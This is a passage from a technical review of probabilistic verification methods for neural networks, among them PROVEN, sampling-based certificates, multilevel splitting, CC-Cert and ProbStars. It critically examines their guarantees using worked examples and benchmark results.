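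Weng and colleagues tested PROVEN on networks that classify images from two standard datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs with 3,072 values each. Both have ten classes, and their pixel values span a range of width one. For each fully connected network, the team picked 10 test images at random and searched for the largest ε at which Hoeffding's form guarantees 99.99%, recomputing the linear bounds at each step. They averaged the results and compared them with the largest ε that CROWN can certify in the worst case.

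| ReLU network | Worst-case radius | Radius at 99.99% | Increase | Radius at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 units | 0.0316 | 0.0556 | 76% | 0.0582 |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024 units | 0.0240 | 0.0352 | 47% | 0.0360 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 units | 0.0096 | 0.0129 | 34% | 0.0130 |
| CIFAR, 5 layers of 2,048 units | 0.0023 | 0.0026 | 16% | 0.0027 |
| CIFAR, 7 layers of 1,024 units | 0.0019 | 0.0021 | 11% | 0.0021 |

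The 99.99% that the paper calls a confidence level is a lower bound on a probability over the noise. It is not statistical confidence, because PROVEN draws no samples.

The last column shows that the radius barely grows when the required probability drops from 99.99% to 5%, because the linear bounds loosen as the box grows. Once the lower bound at x0 itself falls to zero, Hoeffding's form guarantees nothing, and the radius at 99.99% is already close to that point. The looseness of the linear bounds therefore limits these results much more than the tail of the noise does.

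Other results in the paper support this. When Weng and colleagues replaced CROWN with Fast-Lin, an older tool with looser bounds for ReLU networks, the gain fell from 76% to 23% on the two-layer MNIST network and from 11% to 1.6% on the seven-layer CIFAR network. Weng and colleagues suggest that looser bounds also explain the smaller gains on deeper networks. PROVEN adds almost no computing time to the worst-case analysis. In later tests by Wang and Tsiotras, however, it left many problems on larger networks undecided.

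Ten images per network is a small sample but seems adequate for estimating an average. Weng and colleagues repeated the test on a three-layer MNIST network 100 times with newly chosen images. The average gain was 44.75%, with a standard deviation of 1.12 percentage points across repetitions.

The first row probably means that noise of up to 0.0556 per pixel leaves class c ahead of a rival with probability at least 99.99%, because the formula uses the same ε for the noise and the linear bounds. The description of the experiment instead limits the noise to the worst-case radius, but then the ordinary certificate would already cover all the noise and PROVEN would add nothing.

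### The preprint and the conference version

In the first version of *PROVEN*, Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018) tested only fully connected networks and reported a gain of up to about 75%. The abstract of the 2019 version, from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), gives gains of 1.8 times and 3.5 times. The 1.8 figure is the preprint's MNIST result restated as a ratio, since 0.0556 is 1.76 times 0.0316.

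The factor of 3.5 is for a two-layer convolutional network with arctan units, in new tests that used 100 images each. The same architecture with ReLUs gains a factor of 1.4, and a small residual network gains only 4%. The largest gains come from particular smooth activation functions and don't carry over to ReLU networks.

In conference slides on the same work, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues give higher figures of up to 5.4 times for standard networks and 7 times for networks trained to resist attacks. These match the paper's results for Gaussian noise, where the guarantee has a gap.

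### Gaussian noise outside the box

Gaussian noise sometimes falls outside the box for which the tool computed the linear bounds, and there L can be larger than the true margin. Weng and colleagues therefore use a three-sigma rule, limiting the standard deviation so that "99.7% of the density is within" the region. They also write the Gaussian formula with an approximation sign.

The figure of 99.7% is correct for one coordinate. With independent noise on all 784 pixels of an MNIST image, every coordinate must stay within three standard deviations at once, and the probability of this is

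0.9973^784 ≈ 0.12.

So the box holds only about 12% of the probability. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image, it holds about 0.025%.

As with any unbounded input, everything outside the box B has to count as a possible violation:

P(g(X) > 0) ≥ P(L(X) > 0) − P(X outside B).

With several rival classes, one adds up the failure probabilities and then subtracts the probability that the noise falls outside the box only once. If the noise on an MNIST image has a standard deviation of one third of the certified radius, this subtraction reduces a claimed 99.99% guarantee to about 12%.

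The description of the Gaussian experiments suggests another reading, in which the standard deviation stays at no more than a third of the worst-case radius while the box grows. The loss is then smaller. For the two-layer convolutional ReLU network, the box reaches 4.6 standard deviations from the centre, and independent noise leaves it about 0.4% of the time. This lowers the guarantee to 99.6%, so the permitted failure rate of 0.01% is still far too optimistic. For the arctan network with the factor of 5.4, the loss is negligible. But on this reading, the larger radius only shows that the linear bounds still work over a larger region, not that the network is certified against more noise.

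The size of the box matters even with two inputs. For a box of half-width h around (0, 0), the lower bound in the running example is

L = 1.5 − h − (x1 + x2)/2.

| Half-width of the box | P(L > 0) | Probability outside | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations (h = 2) | 7.9% | 0.01% | 8% |
| 3 standard deviations (h = 1.5) | 50.0% | 0.5% | 49% |
| 2 standard deviations (h = 1) | 92.1% | 8.9% | 83% |
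| 1.5 standard deviations (h = 0.75) | 98.3% | 24.9% | 73% |

A larger box captures more of the noise's probability but makes the linear bounds looser. The best size here is very close to two standard deviations, and even that certifies only 83% when the true value is 98.2%.

Without the correction, the last row would be 98.3%, which is invalid because it exceeds the true value. With a box of one standard deviation, the uncorrected formula gives 99.8%, which would put the violation probability at about 0.2% when it is 1.8%.

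Computing the probability that L is positive and X is in the box, instead of subtracting, gives a somewhat better bound. For the box of two standard deviations, it certifies 86%. This requires integrating a Gaussian over a polytope, which is impractical with hundreds of inputs.

The box has to be wider when there are more inputs. To contain 99.99% of independent Gaussian noise on 784 pixels, it must extend about 5.3 standard deviations in each direction. Wang and Tsiotras choose the region by the probability it contains, which avoids the mistake of applying a one-dimensional rule to a whole image.

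PROVEN's theorem also allows the region to be a Euclidean ball instead of a box. A ball with a radius of about 30.6 standard deviations holds the same 99.99% as a box that extends 5.3 standard deviations in each direction, whose corners are 148 standard deviations from its centre. For a first-layer unit with weights of equal size, the ball gives a preactivation range nearly five times narrower, which makes the linear bounds tighter.

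### Characteristic functions

Pilipovsky, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Verification of ReLU Neural Networks via Characteristic Functions*, try to compute the distribution of the network's output directly, without linear bounds. The characteristic function of a random variable X is

φ(t) = E[exp(itX)],

the average of a complex wave with frequency t. It determines the distribution completely. It also exists for every distribution, including the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean.

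The method updates characteristic functions layer by layer. If X1 and X2 are independent, the characteristic function of w1X1 + w2X2 + b is

exp(itb) φ1(w1t) φ2(w2t),

so a weighted sum becomes a product. For the ReLU step, the method uses the identity

2 exp(it·max(0, x)) = 1 + exp(itx) + sgn(x)(exp(itx) − 1),

where sgn(x) is 1 for positive x and −1 for negative x. Averaging both sides gives the characteristic function of the ReLU's output. The terms with sgn(x) become Hilbert transforms, a kind of integral that a computer can approximate on a grid of frequencies. At the end, another Hilbert transform recovers the probability that the output is below a given threshold.

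The method's weak point is the product formula, which multiplies the characteristic functions of the units in a hidden layer as if the units were independent. They generally aren't, even if the network's inputs are, because they depend on the same inputs. Wang and Tsiotras, one of whom also worked on this method, list the independence assumption among the method's limitations.

In the running example the assumption is true, since each unit depends on a different input. But suppose both units had the preactivation x1, so that f = 1.5 − 2 ReLU(x1). Each unit's output would have the same distribution as before, so the method would return the same violation probability of 1.8%, apart from numerical error. The true value is the probability that x1 is at least 0.75, which is 6.7%. The assumption can therefore make the method underestimate the violation probability by a factor of almost four.

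Pilipovsky and colleagues claim in their 2022 preprint that the method passes a distribution through the network without loss of accuracy. In the 2023 version they refer instead to a known error, but the error bounds they cite are for the numerical Hilbert transforms, not the independence assumption.

The main experiment used 1,000 networks with random weights, two Cauchy-distributed inputs and one hidden layer of ten units. In one case, the method estimated the probability of a safe output at 23.6%, when the true value was 27.9%. The preprint reports average errors of about 2 to 3 percentage points at settings that took around 18 seconds per network, and about 10 points at settings that took 0.03 seconds. Shrinking the step of the Hilbert transform from 0.5 to 0.1 didn't reduce the error, so the independence assumption may be contributing to it, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

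The team ran each network on 10,000 random inputs to obtain reference values. A proportion estimated from that many inputs has a standard error of at most half a percentage point, well below the method's average error.

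## Estimates from samples and what they guarantee

Sampling needs only a way to draw inputs from the distribution and run the network on them, whereas PROVEN and the characteristic-function method use the network's weights. If k of n independent inputs violate the property, k/n estimates the violation probability. For the running example under the Gaussian centred at (0, 0), where the true probability is 1.8%, an estimate from 1,000 draws is typically off by about 0.4 percentage points.

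An estimate alone guarantees nothing, because an unlucky draw may contain few violations or none. Sampling can, however, provide a bound with a statistical confidence, which is the probability, over the random draw of samples, that the bound is correct. In the statement "at most 0.1% of inputs violate the property, with 95% confidence", the 95% is this confidence, and the 0.1% is the bound on the probability that a future input violates the property. Weng and colleagues use "confidence" differently for PROVEN, to mean a probability over future inputs.

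### Bounds from a count of violations

If the violation probability is p, then n independent inputs all satisfy the property with probability (1 − p)^n. After n draws without a violation, the 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If n independent runs produce no violation, the violation probability is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence, where 3 approximates the natural logarithm of 20. A bound of one in a million therefore takes about three million runs without a violation. Higher confidence raises the bound only modestly, to 6.9/n at 99.9% and 11.5/n at 99.999%. The network's size and number of inputs don't affect the bound, only how long each run takes.

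In the running example, the true violation probability is 1.8%, and 200 draws contain no violations 2.6% of the time. When that happens, the upper bound is 1.5%, which is below the true value. A 95% confidence level allows such errors in up to one test in twenty.

If some draws violate the property, the Clopper–Pearson bound is the value of p at which k or fewer violations would occur with probability 5%. For 18 violations in 1,000 draws it is 2.7%. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler bound,

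k/n + √(ln(1/β)/(2n)),

with confidence 1 − β. For the same draws this is 5.7%. The inequality is especially wasteful for rare violations, because its second term stays the same however small k is. Even with no violations at all, it would need about 1.5 trillion runs to reach one in a million.

*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* presents PROVERO, a tool that uses sampling to decide, with a chosen confidence, whether the probability of a violation is below a threshold. PROVERO needs no access to the network's weights and also handles networks whose outputs are random. It gave answers in cases where the verifier ERAN was inconclusive, although ERAN checks the stronger claim that no violation exists.

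### Certificates from the smallest margin

Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*, record the margin between the correct class and one rival on each of N noisy inputs. Suppose the smallest margin is not negative. If

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + 1),

the rival wins with probability at most ε, with confidence at least 1 − δ. The proof uses scenario optimization, which takes a constraint that must hold with high probability and imposes it on every sample instead. For one rival, however, this is the zero-violation rule with a larger sample. With ε = 0.1% and δ = 0.00001, the formula requires 25,026 draws, whereas 11,508 are enough for (1 − ε)^N to fall below δ.

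The method certifies robustness to far more noise than PROVEN does. The table shows the largest uniform noise per pixel at which each method guarantees at least a 99.9% probability that the correct class outscores one rival class, averaged over 10 MNIST images.

| ReLU network | Worst-case radius | PROVEN | Sampling | Time, PROVEN | Time, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 20 units | 0.027 | 0.049 | 0.350 | 0.04 s | 77 s |
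| 2 layers of 1,024 units | 0.032 | 0.055 | 0.607 | 0.9 s | 214 s |
| 3 layers of 1,024 units | 0.024 | 0.035 | 0.645 | 22 s | 363 s |
| 4 layers of 1,024 units | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.569 | 67 s | 535 s |

PROVEN's radius shrinks sharply as networks get deeper, but the sampled radius barely changes, which again suggests that the linear bounds are loose. A test on linear classifiers, where linear bounds are exact, supports this explanation because the sampled radius at 99.9% was only about 1.6 times PROVEN's.

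The sampled radii are conservative because a single violation among 25,026 draws prevents certification. A network needs a violation probability of about 0.003% to have an even chance of passing. Anderson and Sojoudi ran the ReLU networks on more than 48,000 fresh inputs at the radii certified for 0.1%, and the networks misclassified at most 0.006% of them.

The search for the largest radius runs a new test at each step. The stated confidence of 99.999% applies to each test separately, so a search with 20 steps guarantees only 99.98% overall. The difference hardly matters here, but it would at 95%. If an engineer tests twenty networks at 95% confidence and each only just exceeds the permitted violation probability, there is about a 64% chance that at least one passes.

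### Guarantees about the whole output

Some applications need to know where the outputs will fall as well as whether they violate one property. Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty*, fit a set around the sampled outputs. The required number of samples is

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + q),

where q is the number of adjustable quantities that describe the set. For a network with two outputs they used an ellipse of fixed shape, described by its centre and size, so q was 3. With ε = 10% and δ = 0.00001, they needed only 291 samples.

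A larger set can be more useful than the tightest one. In another of their examples, the outputs fill the top half of a diamond and are always safe, but the smallest disc around them extends well into the unsafe region. Their method instead chooses a larger disc that stays on the safe side, so it can certify the network.

*SAVER* starts with a required output set and works out how far to expand or shrink it so that it contains the output with a chosen probability. It measures each output's signed distance from the set, which is negative inside and positive outside. One mode uses scenario optimization and takes the largest sampled distance. The other uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the error of the sampled distribution function at all points at once. For an error of at most τ with confidence 1 − β, it requires

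N ≥ ln(2/β)/(2τ²).

In one of the toolbox's examples, a network steers a taxiing aircraft from noisy camera images. The aircraft starts 5 metres from the centreline and should be within 1 metre of it after 100 metres, with probability at least 90%. The network failed this requirement. At 99.9% confidence, scenario optimization needed 126 simulations and expanded the 1-metre limit by 1.25 metres, which guarantees a probability of at least 90%. The other mode used 381 simulations, which took two hours, and expanded the limit by only 0.9 metres. This smaller expansion guarantees only 80%, because the mode chose the limit that contained 90% of the samples and permitted an error of 10 percentage points.

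This mode needs many more samples when the permitted error is smaller. For a probability of 99.9% and an error of 0.1 percentage points, *SAVER* needed 3,800,452 samples, compared with 12,510 for scenario optimization. The extra samples provide an estimate of the probability itself, which scenario optimization does not. A failed scenario test is also weak evidence against a network. With 1,251 samples and a permitted violation probability of 1%, a network whose true violation probability is 0.1% would fail 71% of the time.

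### Conformal inference in NNV3

Conformal inference obtains a similar guarantee by ranking samples. It defines a score that is high when an output is far from a prediction, computes the score for m calibration inputs, and takes the ℓ-th smallest score as a limit. The score of a new input from the same distribution stays within this limit with probability at least ℓ/(m + 1), for any network and any distribution. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) applies this method to networks that label every pixel of an image. It also describes an earlier version that puts a box around the outputs.

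*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) adds a probabilistic mode to a verification tool that otherwise computes sound output sets. The mode first searches at random for a counterexample. It then trains a simpler model to approximate the network, bounds the approximation error by conformal inference, and enlarges the simpler model's output set by that bound. If the enlarged set doesn't touch the unsafe region, the tool reports that the property holds.

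Tumlin and colleagues tested this on TinyYOLO, an object detector from the 2023 verification competition. They chose three of its 72 properties at random, and the tool reported that all three hold, taking 111 to 132 seconds each. The guarantee is that, with confidence of at least 99.9% over the calibration samples, a new input's output falls in the set with probability at least 99.9%. The set may omit the outputs of some inputs, as the researchers acknowledge, so the verdict doesn't rule out a counterexample.

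Each property needed 9,230 calibration samples, the smallest number that gives the two-level guarantee when the limit is the second-highest score (using the highest score would require 6,905). If none of the 9,230 inputs violates a property, counting alone bounds its violation probability at 0.075% with the same confidence. For a single property, the output set therefore adds nothing to the guarantee. But engineers can check one set against many properties or pass it on to a later stage of the analysis.

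### Multilevel splitting for rare violations

A violation probability of 10⁻¹⁰ is too small to estimate from a direct count in most applications. Webb and colleagues use multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into nested events that are each fairly common given the one before. In the running example, the events could be f ≤ 1, f ≤ 0.5 and f ≤ 0. Under the Gaussian centred at (0, 0), the first has probability 34.1%, the second has probability 27.9% given the first, and the third has probability 18.9% given the second. The probability that f ≤ 0 is the product of these, 1.8%. A probability of 10⁻¹⁰ can likewise be written as the product of ten factors of one tenth.

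The algorithm chooses the levels as it goes:

1. It draws N inputs from the input distribution and runs the network on them.
2. It sets the next level so that the tenth of the inputs closest to violating the property pass it. If more than a tenth already violate the property, the level is the violation itself.
3. It records the fraction that passed, discards the other inputs, and replaces them with copies of those that passed.
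4. It moves each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any that would take it back above the level. It also rejects some steps towards less probable inputs, so that the copies follow the input distribution.

It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the level reaches the violation. The estimate is the product of the recorded fractions. If no violation exists, the level would never reach one, so Webb and colleagues stop once the product falls below a cut-off and report zero. In one experiment the cut-off was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹.

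Splitting was tested on 500 properties of a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. A formal verifier had already shown that 172 of the properties fail. Splitting found violations of all 172 and reported a probability of zero for the other 328. Plain sampling with 10¹⁰ inputs missed 8 of the rarest violations and took about 3 minutes per property, compared with about 3 seconds for splitting. For those 8 properties, the plain samples still show with 95% confidence that the violation probability is at most 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, while splitting gives no comparable bound.

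The method also ran on an image classifier with about two million parameters, taking 5 to 15 minutes per estimate. Its results agreed with plain sampling wherever violations were common enough for plain sampling to work. Plain sampling couldn't check the estimates for much rarer violations. Repeated runs gave very similar values for these, but the runs could all share the same error.

The estimate is unbiased if the algorithm samples perfectly at every level and the distribution of the network's output has no jumps. The running example breaks the second condition because f is exactly 1.5 a quarter of the time, but this is harmless there because the first level discards those inputs. Imperfect sampling is the bigger risk. Suppose a network has a narrow region of violations with probability 10⁻⁵ and, elsewhere, a gentle slope that leads to violations with probability 10⁻⁹. An initial sample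 of 10,000 inputs misses the narrow region 90% of the time. When it does, the surviving copies gather on the slope, and unless a random step lands in the narrow region, the estimate is about 10,000 times too low.

Any violation the method finds is a real counterexample, but a result of zero does not prove that there are no violations. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss violations whose probability is below the cut-off, and that it may be unsuitable when an adversary chooses the inputs.

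### Extrapolating from the tail

Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues (2021), in *CC-Cert*, try to certify tiny probabilities from a few thousand samples. They consider random changes to an image, such as rotation, blurring or a change in brightness. Let Z be the largest change in any class probability, and let d be half the gap between the two highest class probabilities for the original image. The decision cannot change while Z is below d. For any t > 0, the Chernoff–Cramér inequality gives

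P(Z ≥ d) ≤ E[exp(tZ)] / exp(td).

The average on the right is unknown, so CC-Cert estimates it from 200 random changes and picks the t that gives the lowest bound. It repeats this 30 times, takes the highest result, and divides it by 0.9 as a safety margin.

The theorem behind CC-Cert puts the chance of understating the bound below one in a billion, assuming that the standard deviation of exp(tZ) is about as large as its mean. But 6,000 samples cannot confirm this assumption if rare changes have large effects. Suppose 99.99% of rotations leave the class probabilities unchanged and the rest flip the decision. The samples miss the harmful rotations 55% of the time, and in those cases CC-Cert reports a bound below 10⁻¹⁰ when the true probability is 10⁻⁴.

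Pautov and colleagues note that a Clopper–Pearson bound of 10⁻⁴ needs at least 10,000 samples, and they attribute their method's advantage to its use of the distribution of Z. This is right, but with n samples, any bound below about 3/n then depends on the assumption about that distribution. A network with a violation probability of 3/n would produce n samples without a violation about 5% of the time, and without an assumption, no calculation on those samples could distinguish it from a network with a lower violation probability.

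Each experiment used 500 test images and compared the certificates with the network's predictions on a grid of fixed settings for each image transformation. The share of images certified was usually slightly below the share classified correctly at every grid setting, which the paper cites as evidence that the bounds are tight. The certified share was higher in two cases. For one CIFAR-10 network under combined changes in scale and brightness, CC-Cert certified 10.4% of images at 10⁻¹⁰, but only 10.2% were classified correctly at every grid setting. If both figures refer to the same images, at least one certified image was misclassified at a grid setting, which is hard to reconcile with a misclassification probability below 10⁻¹⁰.

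### Sampling compared with analytic bounds

Anderson and Sojoudi conclude that researchers should develop sampling methods for random noise instead of adapting worst-case bounds. Their results support this well for deep networks and permitted violation probabilities around 0.1%. Sampling also works with any architecture, with a simulator that contains a network, and with any distribution one can draw from, even if it has no usable formula.

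Analytic bounds work better than sampling when the permitted probability is very small and the network is simple enough to bound well. In the running example, the property holds whenever both inputs are below 0.75. If the inputs are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, the probability that at least one input reaches 0.75 is at most 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁴. This bound takes one line of arithmetic and needs no confidence level. To match it at 95% confidence, sampling would need 47 trillion runs, which would take about a year and a half at a million runs per second.

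Several recent methods combine the two approaches, and their guarantees depend on how they use the samples. Li and colleagues use samples only to decide where to split the input region, so their final range is still guaranteed. Marzari and colleagues use samples to narrow the range of each unit before computing linear bounds. Their result holds, with a chosen confidence, for at least a chosen fraction of the region rather than for every input. Wang and Tsiotras use sampling to approximate probabilities inside an algorithm that is complete in theory, so its verdicts are statistical in practice.

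Neither approach can correct a wrong input distribution. If the running example's inputs are actually centred at (1, 1), three million draws from the Gaussian centred at (0, 0) would still give about 1.8% instead of 75%, and so would exact integration. Recorded inputs can replace an assumed formula, but only if they represent the inputs the system will receive in use.

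## Probabilistic stars: probabilities carried through the network

Linear bounds are loose because one pair of linear functions has to cover every activation pattern, and sampling always leaves some chance of error. Probabilistic stars instead handle each pattern separately. A ReLU network is affine on each pattern, so the inputs with that pattern that violate a linear property form a polytope. The method finds these polytopes by passing sets of inputs through the network layer by layer, then adds their probabilities to get the violation probability.

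### Star sets

A star set contains all points of the form

x = c + Vα, where Cα ≤ d.

The vector c is the centre, and the columns of the matrix V are the generators, the directions x can move from c. The variables α determine how far x moves along each generator, and the linear constraints Cα ≤ d limit these variables. For the box in the running example, c is (0, 0), the generators are (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), and α1 and α2 each lie between −4 and 4.

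An affine layer replaces x with Wx + b. Substituting the formula for x gives

Wx + b = (Wc + b) + (WV)α.

The result is a star with centre Wc + b and generator matrix WV, and the constraints on α stay the same. A polyhedron described by inequalities on x itself would need new inequalities after every layer, and these can take a lot of computation to find. *NNV* (2020), which presents a verification tool, notes that affine maps and intersections with a half-space (all points that satisfy one linear inequality) are easier to compute for stars than for polyhedra. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes tests on ACAS Xu in which switching from polyhedra to stars made an exact analysis over 70 times faster.

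A ReLU acts on one coordinate, x_i = c_i + v_i·α, where v_i is row i of V. If this coordinate can have either sign, the exact algorithm splits the star in two, as *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) explains for sets of images:

- Where the unit is on, the star gains the constraint v_i·α ≥ −c_i, and its centre and generators stay the same.
- Where the unit is off, the star gains the constraint v_i·α ≤ −c_i, and both c_i and v_i become zero.

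No split is necessary if the coordinate x_i has the same sign throughout the star. A tool can check this by solving two linear programs for the smallest and largest values of x_i under the constraints. *NNV* avoids many of these linear programs by first estimating the range of x_i from the limits on each α separately.

### From stars to probabilities

A probabilistic star, or ProbStar, is a star set whose variables α follow a Gaussian distribution. Its probability, as Tran (2025), in *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems*, defines it, is

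P(Cα ≤ d), where α has mean μ and covariance matrix Σ.

In the running example, α1 and α2 are independent standard Gaussians, which gives the inputs the truncated Gaussian centred at (0, 0).

Affine layers and ReLUs change the centre, the generators and the constraints, but never α, so the distribution chosen for the input still applies at the output. After the last layer, the constraints of each star describe all the inputs that share one activation pattern, and the star's probability is the probability of that pattern. The integral for this probability has only as many dimensions as the network has inputs, even if the network has thousands of units.

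Suppose the property fails when the output y satisfies Hy ≤ g. For an output star with centre c and generators V, this means

HVα ≤ g − Hc,

which is a further list of linear constraints on α. Adding them to the star gives the part that violates the property. Two output stars overlap only where some preactivation is exactly zero, and the Gaussian gives these inputs no probability. The violation probability is therefore the sum of the probabilities of the violating parts.

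The network in the running example starts with one star, and its two ReLUs split this into four.

| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output y | Constraint for a violation | Violating probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 1.5 | none possible | 0 |
| on | off | 1.5 − 0.5α1 | α1 ≥ 3 | 0.00066 |
| off | on | 1.5 − 0.5α2 | α2 ≥ 3 | 0.00066 |
| on | on | 1.5 − 0.5α1 − 0.5α2 | α1 + α2 ≥ 3 | 0.01663 |

The sum is 0.01795, or about 1.8%, as before. Putting the α values of each violating part into the input star's formula also gives a set of inputs that violate the property.

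### Measuring a polytope

The second and third stars have violating parts that are boxes in α, so their probabilities are products of one-dimensional ones. The fourth has a slanted edge and needs numerical integration. A standard method, developed by the mathematician Alan Genz, deals with one variable at a time:

1. Draw α1 from the standard Gaussian restricted to its permitted range, here 0 to 4.
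2. Compute the probability that α2 then satisfies the remaining constraints. Here it must lie between 3 − α1 (or 0, if this is negative) and 4.
3. Multiply this by the probability that α1 falls in its own range, here almost exactly one half.
4. Repeat with new draws and average the results.

If α1 is 1, for instance, α2 must be at least 2. This has a probability of 2.3%, so the draw contributes 1.1%. With 10,000 random draws, the average has a standard error of about 0.03 percentage points, compared with 0.13 points for counting violations among 10,000 random inputs. Programs usually reduce the error further with quasi-random numbers, which cover the range more evenly than independent draws.

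With more variables, each variable's range depends on the values already drawn. The method also needs an extension when a star has more constraints than variables, as most stars from real networks do, because the constrained sums are then linearly dependent.

The result is still an estimate, usually with a small error, but the reported error margin is statistical and not a guaranteed bound. The method uses random numbers only to estimate the probabilities of polytopes it has already found. Unlike input sampling, it therefore cannot miss a violating region with a probability of 10⁻¹², although its estimate of that probability may be inaccurate.

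### Dropping improbable stars

The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of stars. Verifiers that give only a yes-or-no answer can keep a single star per layer by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines. This introduces a new variable for the unit's output, which can lie anywhere between the lines. The new variable does not have a Gaussian distribution, so this shortcut does not work for ProbStars.

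Tran, Choi and colleagues, in *StarV*, a 2025 paper on the tool of that name, use a threshold instead. The approximate algorithm drops any intermediate star whose probability is below the threshold, which also avoids all the stars that later splits would have produced from it. If L is the violating probability of the stars that remain and D is the total probability of those dropped, then

L ≤ P(input in the box and violation) ≤ L + D,

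because the dropped stars might contain no violations or nothing else.

In the running example with the Gaussian centred at (1, 1), a threshold of 5% drops three of the four stars, which together hold 4.4% of the probability. The remaining star, where both units are on, has a violating probability of 71.2%. The probability of a violation inside the box therefore lies between 71.2% and 75.6%, and its true value is 71.8%.

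Even with a low threshold, the range can be wide, because the probabilities of thousands of dropped stars can add up to a large total. On one ACAS Xu network, a threshold of 10⁻⁵ reduced the number of output stars from 376,352 to 4,874 and the running time from 1,287 seconds to 228. The lower bound was 0.0004%, but the upper bound was 5.4%. The algorithm must have dropped more than 5,000 stars to produce that gap, since each had a probability below 10⁻⁵.

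The filter adds computation because it requires the probabilities of intermediate stars as well as those of the final violating parts. On another network, it reduced the number of output stars from 500 to 190 but saved less than a second out of 7.5 seconds.

### ACAS Xu and the rocket lander

Tran's group introduced ProbStars in 2023 and tested them on two benchmarks, ACAS Xu and rocket lander. The ACAS Xu networks have six hidden layers. The rocket lander networks, which control a simulated landing, have nine inputs, five hidden layers of 20 units each and three outputs. *A Zonotopic Dempster-Shafer Approach to the Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks* (Goubault and Putot, 2024) reprints many of the ProbStar results.

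Each property is defined over a box of inputs. In the experiments, the inputs followed independent Gaussians centred in the box, with each side three standard deviations from the centre. ACAS Xu property 2 is the "clear of conflict" requirement from the counting experiments. Property 3 forbids giving "clear of conflict" the lowest score in certain other situations. For the rocket, property 1 requires a control action that stops the craft from tilting further to the right, and property 2 is similar.

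| Property and network | Bounds with threshold 10⁻⁵ | Time | "Exact" probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu 2, network 1-6 | 0.0003% to 5.3% | 207 s | 0.0019% | 1,424 s |
| ACAS Xu 2, network 2-9 | 0.03% to 10.7% | 505 s | 0.10% | 4,561 s |
| ACAS Xu 2, network 3-1 | 3.1% to 7.3% | 203 s | 4.5% | 1,086 s |
| ACAS Xu 2, network 3-6 | 2.1% to 10.7% | 452 s | 3.4% | 5,224 s |
| ACAS Xu 3, network 1-7 | 98.01% to 98.04% | 4.7 s | 97.7% | 3.6 s |
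| Rocket 1, network 0 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ to 6.7% | 1,159 s | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 5,904 s |
| Rocket 2, network 0 | 0 to 10.5% | 2,216 s | 0 | 13,133 s |

A yes-or-no verifier would return "violated" for all four networks tested on ACAS Xu property 2, but their estimated violation probabilities differ by a factor of more than 2,000. If their errors are not too large, these estimates distinguish the networks, unlike the overlapping intervals from the counting experiments.

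The threshold makes the analysis of ACAS Xu property 2 between 3 and 12 times faster across the nine networks that Goubault and Putot list. But the bounds are at least 3 percentage points apart on all nine, so the fast version could not prove that any network's violation probability is at most 1%. It is more useful for proving that a network exceeds such a limit, as it does for networks 3-1 and 3-6.

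The violation probability of zero for the rocket's second property could be a stronger result than a zero from sampling, because if no output star intersects the unsafe region, the property holds everywhere in the box, apart from rounding errors.

In the 2025 paper, Tran and colleagues computed bounds for 90 combinations of ACAS Xu property and network. This took roughly 24 hours on 16 processor cores, and each combination took between 5 seconds and 2 hours. For property 2 on network 1-6, the verifier NNenum found a counterexample in 1.6 seconds, while the full ProbStar analysis took 1,287 seconds. NNenum can stop at the first violation, but computing the probability requires finding all of them.

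### Probabilities before rescaling

Tran and colleagues describe the input as a truncated Gaussian, which would normally give the input box a total probability of 1, but they do not rescale the probabilities they report. Their table gives the box a probability of 0.986574, the probability that five independent Gaussians all stay within three standard deviations of their means. They report the same probability of violating property 3 on network 1-7, while random sampling from the box gives 1. Goubault and Putot confirm with a set-based proof that every input in the box violates the property.

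Dividing by 0.986574 gives the probability of a violation among inputs in the box, which changes a small probability very little. For the untruncated Gaussian, Tran and colleagues also list a range that counts everything outside the box as a possible violation. For property 2 on network 1-6, this raises the upper bound from 0.0009% to 1.34% even without a threshold, because 1.34% of the Gaussian lies outside the box.

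### Behaviour over time

The same approach works for a network that controls a physical system, as long as the next state depends linearly on the current state and the network's action. On each star the action is an affine function of α, so the next state is too. Each time the network runs again, its ReLUs may split the star further. The whole trajectory is therefore an affine function of the original α on each star, and a condition at any time step becomes a linear constraint on α.

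ProbStar Temporal Logic uses this to express requirements about sequences of events. Its formulas combine linear conditions on the state with "and", "or", "not", "at the next step", "always" and "eventually", over a fixed number of discrete steps. For example, "always x ≤ 1 for three steps" means that three linear constraints, one per step, all hold, and "eventually x ≤ 1 within three steps" means that at least one of them does.

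The algorithm rewrites the whole formula as a list of alternatives, each of which is a set of linear constraints that must hold together and is therefore a ProbStar. Unlike the output stars of a single network, these alternatives can overlap, because a trajectory may satisfy the condition at several steps. Adding their probabilities would count such trajectories more than once. Tran uses inclusion-exclusion, which for two alternatives is

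P(S1 or S2) = P(S1) + P(S2) − P(S1 and S2).

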